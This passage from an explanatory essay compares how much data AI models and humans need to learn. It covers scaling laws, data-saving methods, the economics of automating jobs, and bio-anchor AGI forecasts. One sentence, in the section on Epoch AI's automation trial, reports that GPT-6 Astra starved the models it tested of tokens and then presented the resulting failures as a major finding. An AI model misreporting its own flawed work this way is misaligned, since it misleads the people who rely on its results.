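The size term is therefore β/α times as large as the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. If N now grows without limit, the size term disappears. The data term can then rise to (1 + β/α) times its old value before the loss gets any worse. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can cut the data by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

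With the original constants, this comes to 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, it is about 7. A finite network saves less data, and the compute required rises quickly, as the table shows for the corrected constants.

| Parameters multiplied by | Data divided by | Training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 (roughly brain size, on Patel's figures) | 4.1 | 4.8 |
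| 100 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 160 |
| no limit | 7.1 | no limit |

Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. For Llama 4 Scout, dividing the 200,000-fold gap in tokens by 7.1 still leaves a factor of 28,000. He concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". He also says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true if they are close to the measured ones. If α and β were equal, they would both have to be about 0.1, around a third of their measured values, for unlimited size to cut the data a thousandfold.

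### Cheap text and scarce experience

Knoche replies that AI companies have had more text than they could afford to train on, so they looked for the lowest loss per unit of compute. Evolution faced the opposite shortage, because an animal's lifespan limits its experience, while a bigger brain only needs more food. He therefore expects a brain to have a huge number of parameters and learn from very little data, which is a very inefficient way to use compute to get a low loss.

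The Chinchilla law can estimate how badly a very large network would perform if trained on as little data as a human gets. A network with 100 trillion parameters that reads a person's 200 million words once needs about 1.2e23 FLOP, less than GPT-3's training run. The table compares it with a network that uses the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter, counting each word as one token and using the law's corrected constants.

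| | Brain-like split | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 trillion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 200 million | 630 billion |
| Training FLOP | 1.2e23 | 1.2e23 |
| Predicted loss | 3.74 | 2.03 |
| Perplexity | 42 | 7.6 |

Companies also use a lot of data because small models are cheaper to run, so a developer who expects many users will often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Patel's factor of about 10 applies only at the best split between model size and data. Unlimited size would save much more data for an overtrained small model. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens has a size term more than five times its data term. By the scaling law, an unlimited network could reach the same loss with about 1/170 of the text. That saving is much larger than a factor of 7, but the network would still need about 450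 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads.

Knoche's main example is the self-driving car, which he argues needs so many miles of training because its onboard network is small. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers if the rest of the driving software used none of it. The brain has 3,000 to 5,000 times as many synapses.

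If driving follows the Chinchilla law, however, more miles can make up for only a little of the difference. Swapping the two terms in the same algebra shows that, even with unlimited data, a network more than about seven times smaller than the one in the best split would never match it. Knoche accepts that each onboard computer limits how reliable a car can be, and thinks solving self-driving might take better hardware. It's also unclear how much of a brain a driver needs, since Waymo's cars already drive themselves.

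### How far the law can stretch

These calculations apply the law well outside the range where anyone has tested it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A brain has about 6,000 times as many synapses as their largest model had parameters, and a person's 200 million words are one twenty-fifth the size of the smallest data set.

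The formula also contains assumptions that may not hold for a brain. Based on theory about how training converges, Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the data term doesn't depend on network size. They also assumed that a model sees its data only once, and a learner that goes over the same experience many times could do better than the formula predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't regard α and β as fixed, and encouraged other researchers to find training methods that raise them.

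Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fits badly only for the runs with the least data per parameter. Five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, and the cause is unclear. A person gets far less data than that, about 0.000002 words per synapse. If those five runs are a guide, ordinary training with that little data per parameter would produce even higher losses than the formula predicts.

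Even if the formula has the right form, its constants are uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. All of these forecasts assumed 20 tokens per parameter, which is far from the brain's ratio.

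Finally, the law predicts loss rather than the skills that Patel's gap is about. Knoche points out that in 2022 language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, yet people could do many things those models couldn't. A network might therefore need much less data to become as capable as a person than to reach a low loss, but we can't calculate how much less from the law.

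A direct experiment is more informative than extending the law. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person encounters, with no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, making the model larger soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because the larger model overfitted, meaning that it learned details of its training text that didn't carry over to new text.

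The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then fell steadily as networks grew, toward an estimated 3.43 for a network of unlimited size, compared with 3.75 for the best ordinary recipe. The ordinary recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach 3.43.

Further increases in size alone would have helped little, though, because on the fitted curve the 1.4-billion-parameter network was already within 0.04 of the loss of an infinitely large one. Kim and colleagues got a larger improvement by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that this method, with unlimited networks of unlimited size, would reach a loss of 3.17 and cut the data needed by a factor of 5.17. The measured reduction with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters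 each was a factor of 3.75.

These results count against the idea that a bigger network is enough, but they don't rule out Gwern's theory. The largest of these networks had seven parameters per token, while a brain has about 500,000 synapses per word. Gwern also expects the benefit to depend on very high learning rates and carefully chosen data, which this experiment didn't test. Byrnes grants that the size theory is coherent but thinks it is wrong, partly because the brain's circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model and because people learn continuously.

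### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to save data is to train on it more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on fresh text, and that the gains from further passes shrank quickly. Four passes take the same compute as one pass over four times as much text, so repeating text saves data with little extra compute. Companies that could still get new text had little reason to do this. That may be changing, since Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

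In a contest called Slowrun, entrants get 100 million tokens and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on new text wins. *q0* (2026) reports a baseline that matched the loss an ordinary recipe reaches with a billion tokens. This tenfold saving in data is more than the most possible under the Chinchilla law, even with a network of unlimited size. However, the ordinary recipe used only three network sizes and may work poorly with so little text.

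Another method is to generate new text from the existing training corpus. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find pairs of related documents in the corpus and train a model to write one document in each pair from the other. They then use the model to generate a much larger collection of new documents from the whole corpus. They say these are more than paraphrases, because the model picks out the core idea of a document and writes a new account around it.

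The writing model learns only from the original corpus, so it can't pass on knowledge from a stronger model, though Knoche notes that an outside program helps find the pairs. Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on up to a trillion tokens, and it did consistently better than a model trained on repeated copies of the original text. Knoche reports that the method gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. Finding the pairs, training the writer and generating the documents all take extra compute.

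The third method trains models on non-language data before text. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used grids of cells in which every cell changes at each step according to its neighbors. A different small, random neural network sets the rule for each sequence, so a model can predict the next cell only by working out the rule from what came before. They trained models on 164 million tokens of these grids before any text. The models then predicted language up to 6% better and learned up to 1.6 times faster. Training on the grids first also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

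Knoche presented the grids as a way to save both data and compute, but later tests don't support this claim. Stern and colleagues reproduced most of the gain, at 5.4%, but it disappeared when they changed the random numbers that the network starts from, because this helped the ordinary model more than the one trained on grids. With the same total compute, training partly on grids never led to a lower loss than training only on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better than training on grids.

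The grids helped in one case, when Stern and colleagues added them to a fixed amount of text without counting the extra compute. The gain held at 50 million and 100 million tokens but was gone by a billion. So a model trained on about as many words as a child hears may learn something useful from the grids, but doing so takes more compute. The models also forgot what they had learned from the grids once they started training on text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the models' language.

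Beyond the first few repeats, then, saving data generally costs compute, which is Knoche's broader claim. The five-network system from Kim and colleagues shows how steep the price can get. At the roughly 16 passes over the text that they recommend for networks of this size, training took about:

6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5 ≈ 1.3e20 FLOP

At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 200 million tokens would train a network of 10 million parameters in a single pass, using 1.2e16 FLOP. The system used about 11,000 times as much. A single network of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by eight others, kept 83% of the gain from averaging. It takes less compute to run than the eight, but they still have to be trained first.

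The brain may also use more computation to learn from less data. At 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1e24 FLOP while taking in 200 million words, or 5e15 FLOP per word. Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.4e12 FLOP per token, roughly 2,000 times less. But the brain uses much of its computation for seeing, moving and running the body. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, 1e13 FLOP/s, the ratio also falls to about 20.

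## Does the learning gap protect human jobs?

Even if models never learn from as few examples as people do, employers could still replace people with them. How a worker learned the job matters to an employer only if it affects the price of the work. The cost of educating a person is spread over one career of perhaps 80,000 hours, while the cost of training a model is spread over the combined working hours of all its copies.

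In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who would finish near retirement and could then work on only one project at a time. A model that needs to read as much code is still worth training, because its developer can process the code in months and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

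### The break-even point

A short formula gives the amount of work a model must do before it has paid for its training:

hours needed = training cost ÷ (wage − inference cost per hour of work)

Suppose that training costs $1 billion, a worker costs $50 an hour, and running the model costs $10 for each hour of human work it replaces. The model then saves $40 an hour and recovers its training cost after 25 million hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is a year's work for 12,500 people, or about one in 13,000 employed Americans. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. If each agent did an hour's worth of human work in an hour, 33 million agents would finish 25 million hours of work in about 45 minutes.

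A developer takes much longer to recover the cost of teaching a model a job that few people do. Suppose an existing model needs $20 million of expert-written examples to learn a job that employs 100 people. At the same wage and inference cost, the model has to replace 500,000 hours of work for the developer to recover that money. The 100 people work 200,000 hours a year, so this would take two and a half years even if the model replaced all of them on the first day. If only ten people did the job, it would take 25 years.

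The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Cost of learning | Saving per hour | Work years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | $1 billion | $40 | 12,500 |
| General model, including experiments and failed runs | $10 billion | $40 | 125,000 |
| General model, inference at $35 an hour | $1 billion | $15 | 33,000 |
| General model, with a person checking for half of each hour saved | $1 billion | $15 | 33,000 |
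| Narrow job | $20 million | $40 | 250 |

Even if training costs $10 billion, doing the work of fewer than one in 1,000 American workers for a year would repay it. The saving per hour is more likely to determine whether training pays off, because if it falls to zero, no amount of work will repay the cost.

An inference cost of $10 an hour is too low for some uses of the best models. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. That is about $35 per hour of running. But the formula uses the cost per hour of *human* work replaced, which depends on how long the task would have taken a person. At a wage of $50 an hour, using the model for a $26.54 task saves money only if the task would have taken a person more than 32 minutes.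 If it would have taken four hours, the model costs less than $7 per hour replaced. Fable 5.2 also wrote almost four times as much as the median model on these tests, so most models are much cheaper to run. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks.

Checking the model's work reduces the saving too. If a person spends a fraction r of each replaced hour on checking and correcting, the saving is:

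saving per hour = wage × (1 − r) − inference cost

If an hour of work costs $50 from a human and $10 from the model, the saving falls to zero when each hour replaced needs 48 minutes of human checking (r = 0.8). Cheaper training can't produce a saving if the model's work needs that much correction.

### What a person's education costs

The US Department of Agriculture's last estimate of what parents spend on a child was $233,610 up to age 17, for a child born in 2015 to a middle-income married couple. That is roughly $325,000 at 2026 prices. It covers housing, food, childcare and similar expenses, but not college or the value of the parents' time. American public schools spent about $16,500 per pupil in 2023, according to the Census Bureau. At that rate, 13 years of school cost about $215,000.

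Four years of tuition at a public university in the student's home state adds about $46,000. The student also gives up four years of full-time pay, which comes to $160,000 assuming $40,000 a year, close to what young high school graduates earn. With the earlier costs, the total is roughly $750,000 per person, so $1 billion would raise and educate about 1,300 people.

The $750,000 cost of a worker's upbringing, spread over a career of 80,000 hours, is a little over $9 an hour. A $1 billion model would have to do about 107 million hours of work to bring its training cost down to the same hourly rate. That is more than four times the 25 million hours it needs to break even, because the break-even formula compares the model with a wage and leaves out the cost of upbringing.

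The comparison can reasonably leave out the cost of raising and educating a person, because parents, taxpayers and students pay almost all of it. Employers pay only through the higher wages that educated people can ask for. Most of the $750,000 would be spent even if models did all the work, since parents don't raise children to supply employers with workers. Schooling is the part that society could cut, but people also value it for other reasons.

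### Why copying encourages larger training runs

The ability to copy a model also affects how much a developer should spend on training. Epoch AI described this in 2025 with a simple formula for the output of an AI system:

output ∝ I × T^c

I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c measures how well one can substitute for the other. Running twice as many copies doubles the output. More training makes each copy more efficient, for example by letting a smaller model do the work of a larger one. Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

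Suppose an AI's productivity is proportional to its training compute, and a company uses 1e26 FLOP for training and 1e26 for inference. If the company doubles both, it can run twice as many copies, each twice as productive, and get four times the output. Extra schooling doesn't have this effect because it makes only one person better at one job.

By the same formula, when c is 1, the cheapest way to produce a given output is to spend equally on training and inference. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 fits this only loosely, because the half that didn't go to inference also paid for experiments. Under this rule, a developer with more customers should spend more on training, even if a smaller run would have produced a usable model. The enormous gap between a model's training and a person's education therefore reflects both how many customers the developer expects and how inefficiently models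 learn.

Epoch AI says the tradeoff between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and each task has some level of training beyond which more training no longer helps. The calculation also holds prices constant, although a large increase in the supply of some kind of work would lower what customers pay for it. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

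### Is inference getting cheaper?

Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, in January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for four hundredths of a cent (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

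How fast AI costs fall depends on the type of task and how long models have been able to do it. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in game puzzles. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when models first achieve it, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

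Other methods give slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but found that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks had stayed flat or risen because they use more computation per question. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. His index roughly halves each year, but it is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training changed the yearly rate by an amount equal to two-thirds of the measured decline. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

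The price that matters to an employer is the price per completed task. Epoch AI's and Zhu's figures can both be right, because Epoch AI's describes buyers who want the same quality as last year at today's price, while Zhu's describes buyers who keep moving to better models that think for longer.

Falling prices would lower the break-even point only modestly where inference already costs much less than the worker. If inference fell 13-fold, from $10 to $0.77 an hour, the $1 billion model would need about 20 million hours of work to pay for itself instead of 25 million. The fall would matter much more where inference costs more than the worker. A model that costs $60 per hour of work replaced can't compete with a $50 wage, but after the same fall it would cost less than $5. Such a fall would also let models compete in countries where people earn $5 an hour. Chip supply might still limit how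 fast this happens, although Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

### How much work is out of reach?

Patel expects AI companies to automate the common parts of white-collar work without matching human sample efficiency. Accountants and analysts at different companies do many of the same tasks, so a developer can buy examples of each task, have the model practice it, and sell the trained model to all of those companies. He points out that older software took over much of the work of bank tellers and travel agents because it was predictable enough.

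He thinks other jobs, including software engineering, involve new problems every day that nobody could have prepared a model for. He'd bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, partly because AI makes their work more valuable.

The LessWrong essay on why AI systems seem to need so much practice is more pessimistic about how much work this protects. It argues that rapid automation could follow even if models always need 100 times as much data as people, because running another copy can cost far less than a salary. On this view, people keep an advantage only where automating the work, including the data, training and inference, costs more than the wages it would save, and the work also changes faster than a model can be trained for it or learn it from a prompt.

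The two positions agree on the economics but disagree about how many jobs are full of problems that nobody can prepare for, and about how much models can learn from a prompt. The formula shows why a factor of 100 in data can be decisive in one job and unimportant in another. If a model needed only a hundredth of the $20 million of expert data, it would recover the cost in nine days instead of two and a half years in the job employing 100 people, and in three months instead of 25 years in the job employing ten. A model used by millions of people recovers its cost quickly either way.

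### Buying the examples

Patel expects the companies that sell expert examples and practice environments to go from earning billions of dollars a year to tens of billions soon. At the assumed $20 million per job, each $1 billion would cover 50 jobs. The US government's occupational classification lists 867 detailed occupations, so spending $20 million on each would total about $17 billion, a third of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. The actual cost would be much higher, because many of those occupations contain dozens of specialties and some are mostly physical. Still, the cost is affordable for occupations of ordinary size. Repaying $20 million would take 500,000 hours of work, which the roughly 1.5 million accountants and auditors in the US would do in about 20 minutes.

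Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests for tax work, gives an idea of what such data consists of. It has 50 simulated clients with 1,789 files between them, including conflicting records and incomplete instructions. One client, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027.

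Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of it. But the example is useful because the rule the agent left out is public and almost certainly appears many times in a frontier model's training data. The agent failed to recognize that the client needed to know the rule. A good accountant learns to recognize what clients need to know after working with a few of them, and a developer can try to teach a model the same habit with many simulated clients. Nobody has shown how many simulated clients it takes before the habit carries over to problems outside the training set.

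### What happened when companies tried it

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own work and reported the results in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the output against the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that a model could take over the task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

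Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them, and the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the job is automated. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models.

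The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer produced a clean one. This comparison is a small test of sample efficiency in a real workplace.

Hong and colleagues had already removed basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested newer models in November, including those two, and that again none met its standard for employees.

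AI agents have improved faster at freelance work, but from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an agent's work on a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, as at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise came from better software around the models. A client who used Fable 5 for every project would get acceptable work on about one in six, and would have to check the results to find out which ones were acceptable.

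These results fit Patel's division between predictable and unpredictable work, but they also show the boundary moving quickly. They can't show whether it is moving because developers bought data for more kinds of work or because the models got better at learning new ones. The difference matters for jobs too small for developers to buy data for, since models would learn to do those jobs only if they got better at learning.

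### Has employment fallen?

AI has already replaced some human work within jobs. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that one in five had used AI to do work they would once have given to a coworker or contractor. Most of this doesn't show up in employment statistics, because the coworker usually still has a job.

The best-known evidence of lost jobs is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. It used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested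 that models replace the book knowledge that new graduates bring, but not the knowledge people gain on the job.

That explanation fits the learning gap well, since pretraining readily supplies book knowledge, while job experience is hard to obtain. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the pattern when they left out technology companies. A study by Yale's Budget Lab, also from 2025, looked at the whole labor market and found no clear sign that the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. The two studies are compatible if the losses fell on a small group of young workers.

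Even a model that passes the break-even point may not reduce employment in an occupation. Cheaper software could lead companies to order much more of it, and they might then need more engineers to specify and check it, as Patel expects. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models of a more extreme case, in which machines do essentially all work. Growth speeds up dramatically and workers' share of income falls. Wages may fall too, but even in this case they may rise, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be more money.

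### Where learning from few examples matters

The learning gap most clearly protects people who do rare tasks. If replacing a worker saves $40 an hour, a developer that wants to recover its money within a year can spend at most $80,000 on data for each worker it replaces. Spending $20 million is therefore reasonable for a job with at least 250 workers. For a specialist who restores one type of church organ, almost any custom dataset costs too much, so a model has to rely on training done for other purposes.

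A lot of workplace knowledge is just as rare, even in common jobs. An accountant at a particular company knows which manager reads the footnotes and which supplier always sends invoices late, but often hasn't written any of it down. A new employee learns each of these things from a few incidents over several months. A model can use such knowledge if someone puts it in the prompt, but someone has to notice it first. This will be easier for models at companies that record more of their work.

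Fast-changing work also leaves less time to recover the cost of training. If a $20 million dataset is out of date after a year, it needs 250 workers to pay for itself, and if it lasts only three months, it needs 1,000. But some fast-changing work is easier for models than this suggests. Tax rules change every year, but the government publishes the changes, and a model can read them in its prompt. The work is harder when nobody has written down the new rules yet, as with a new kind of fraud or in the first weeks after a competitor changes its prices.

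In physical work, a developer can copy a robot's software for almost nothing, but each copy needs its own arm, motors and maintenance, which reduce the saving per hour. This cost can be small, since a robot that costs $50,000 and lasts 10,000 hours adds $5 an hour. Recording a million hours of demonstrations at $25 an hour would cost $25 million, which the savings would cover after about 360 work years, a small part of the work in any large manual occupation. But millions of hours of demonstrations haven't yet been enough for open-ended physical work, so the training cost in the formula is unknown and an investor can't calculate a break-even point.

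## What do the comparisons say about when AGI will arrive?

An investor can calculate a break-even point only for work that a model can learn at some price. Forecasters of AGI want to know when models will be able to learn nearly all cognitive work. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, the best-known attempt to estimate that date, started from the comparisons with brains and evolution, and its method has held up much better than the date it gave.

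### From brain size to a date

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and then the year in which a developer could afford that much.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are two of her six answers to the first part, and she gave them only 15% of the weight between them. She put 65% on three hypotheses that start from the size of a brain and apply the training methods companies already use:

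training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra assumed that the model would run at 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of examples it needs then grows almost in proportion to its parameter count, as in existing networks.

She was least sure about the length of an example, which she called the effective horizon. A model that becomes transformative just by predicting what comes next can learn from every second of experience, while one that has to practice learning a profession might get one lesson from a whole year. A year has about 3e7 seconds, so this choice alone changes the estimate by about seven orders of magnitude.

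| Hypothesis | Weight | Median training FLOP, with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 1e28 |
| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 20% | 1e31 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3e33 |
| Brain-sized network, examples of hours to days | 30% | between 1e31 and 1e38 |
| Brain-sized network, examples of months to years | 15% | 1e38 |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 1e41 |
| More than any of these | 10% | not estimated |

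The middle of this distribution is near 1e35 FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. For the last row, she assumed that nobody would train a transformative model this century.

To estimate a date, Cotra projected how much developers would spend on a single run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required. For the hypotheses that required less computation, she assumed that algorithms would halve the requirement about every three years and could improve a hundredfold in total. Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100, according to a published abstract of her report.

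In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had come to think that a model able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about transformative AI. Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, built that idea into the calculation in 2023. In his version, models that can do part of AI research speed up progress before they can do all of it, and the median is 2043.

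### What the forecast got wrong

Scott Alexander compared the forecast with six years of data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements. The main quantity is effective compute, which is the FLOP used in the largest training runs multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table's forecast for FLOP alone is implied by the forecasts for effective compute and algorithmic efficiency.

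| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in the largest runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

On a log scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Cotra took her rate mainly from a study of image-recognition networks, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than they would on a transformative task. Alexander explains that progress is actually slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and fast at the frontier. At the measured rate, algorithmic progress would have reached her hundredfold limit in a little over four years.

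Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also identified it as a weak point, in a critique mainly about Moore's law.

These growth rates allow a rough comparison with Cotra's scale. Grok 4's training run used about 5e26 FLOP in 2025. After five years of threefold annual efficiency gains, that is equivalent to 5e26 × 3^5, or about 1.2e29 FLOP, in 2020 terms, which is almost a million times less than 1e35. At 10.7-fold growth a year, developers would reach 1e35 in just under six years, by 2031. Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's inputs into Davidson's model.

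The corrected date assumes that both trends continue, though the growth in FLOP may have slowed since Grok 4. If the largest runs stayed at 5e26 FLOP while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would not reach 1e35 until about the end of 2037.

The predicted date of AGI depends less on biology than the number of anchors might suggest. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the date by about one year. Carlsmith's full range for the brain's compute spans four orders of magnitude, which moves the date by about four years. Alexander found that the model's estimates barely changed when he dropped every anchor except a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days.

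### What passing 1e24 FLOP settled

Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took more than 1e24 FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime. The largest training runs since then have used hundreds of times as much compute, and none has produced AGI.

This refutes the claim that a lifetime's worth of computation is enough with the algorithms companies had at the time, though hardly anyone made that claim. Cotra had raised the requirement to 1e28 FLOP before giving the lifetime anchor its 5%. By the calculation above, Grok 4 passed that too, in 2020 terms. That rules out more than half of the outcomes she considered possible under this anchor, so its 5% should fall to about 2%.

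But a training run tests only the algorithm it uses. If a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, humans reach adult competence on 1e24 FLOP, and training more language models can't rule out that engineers will build another learner that does the same. If a brain runs at 1e17 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training used only five lifetimes of computation, which may be too few for an algorithm that learns somewhat less efficiently than a child.

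### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected this method in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. For example, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast in 1988, expecting supercomputers to match people by about 2010.

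The measurements in earlier sections mostly support Yudkowsky on this point. The ratio of Grok 4's training to a person's learning is more than a hundred times larger in energy than in computation. The two ratios would be much closer if the model and the person used resources in the same way.

He also expected a new way of building AI to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander argues that this had not happened by 2026. Scaling kept working, and the one change in trend since the forecast, when models began around 2024 to reason at length before answering, was too small to count as a new paradigm.

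Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's median was too late, though. He had reasoned that if current methods would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, researchers would probably find better ones first. But according to Alexander, the current methods turned out to be faster than Cotra thought. If so, her mistake was one of measurement, and a skeptic of the whole approach could not have known in advance which number was wrong.

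### What the data gap might mean

In Cotra's model, if AI systems need many more examples than people, training takes more FLOP, which growth in computing eventually supplies. Several other writers think this gap in sample efficiency is evidence about the methods themselves.

Steven Byrnes thinks language models lack a learning algorithm that the human brain has. He argues that a human-level AI using such an algorithm might run on one consumer graphics card, at around 1e14 FLOP/s. Running it for a billion seconds would take 1e23 FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3's training used, and would cost roughly $120,000 to $560,000 at the prices Denain and Wu assume for pretraining. If he is right, computation hasn't been the constraint on AGI for years. AGI would arrive soon after somebody found the algorithm, and trends in chips or spending couldn't predict when.

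Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the same gap as a reason to think AGI is far off. Bouchard argues that learning from few examples is an unsolved research problem and that scaling doesn't solve it. The Chinchilla law supports the claim about scaling, since even a network of unlimited size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about seven. But Bouchard's conclusion also depends on the missing ideas being hard to find, and sample efficiency doesn't indicate whether they are. Byrnes and Bouchard can therefore accept the same measurements and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

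In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, framed the problem as one of generalization. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble a more extreme version of the first. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

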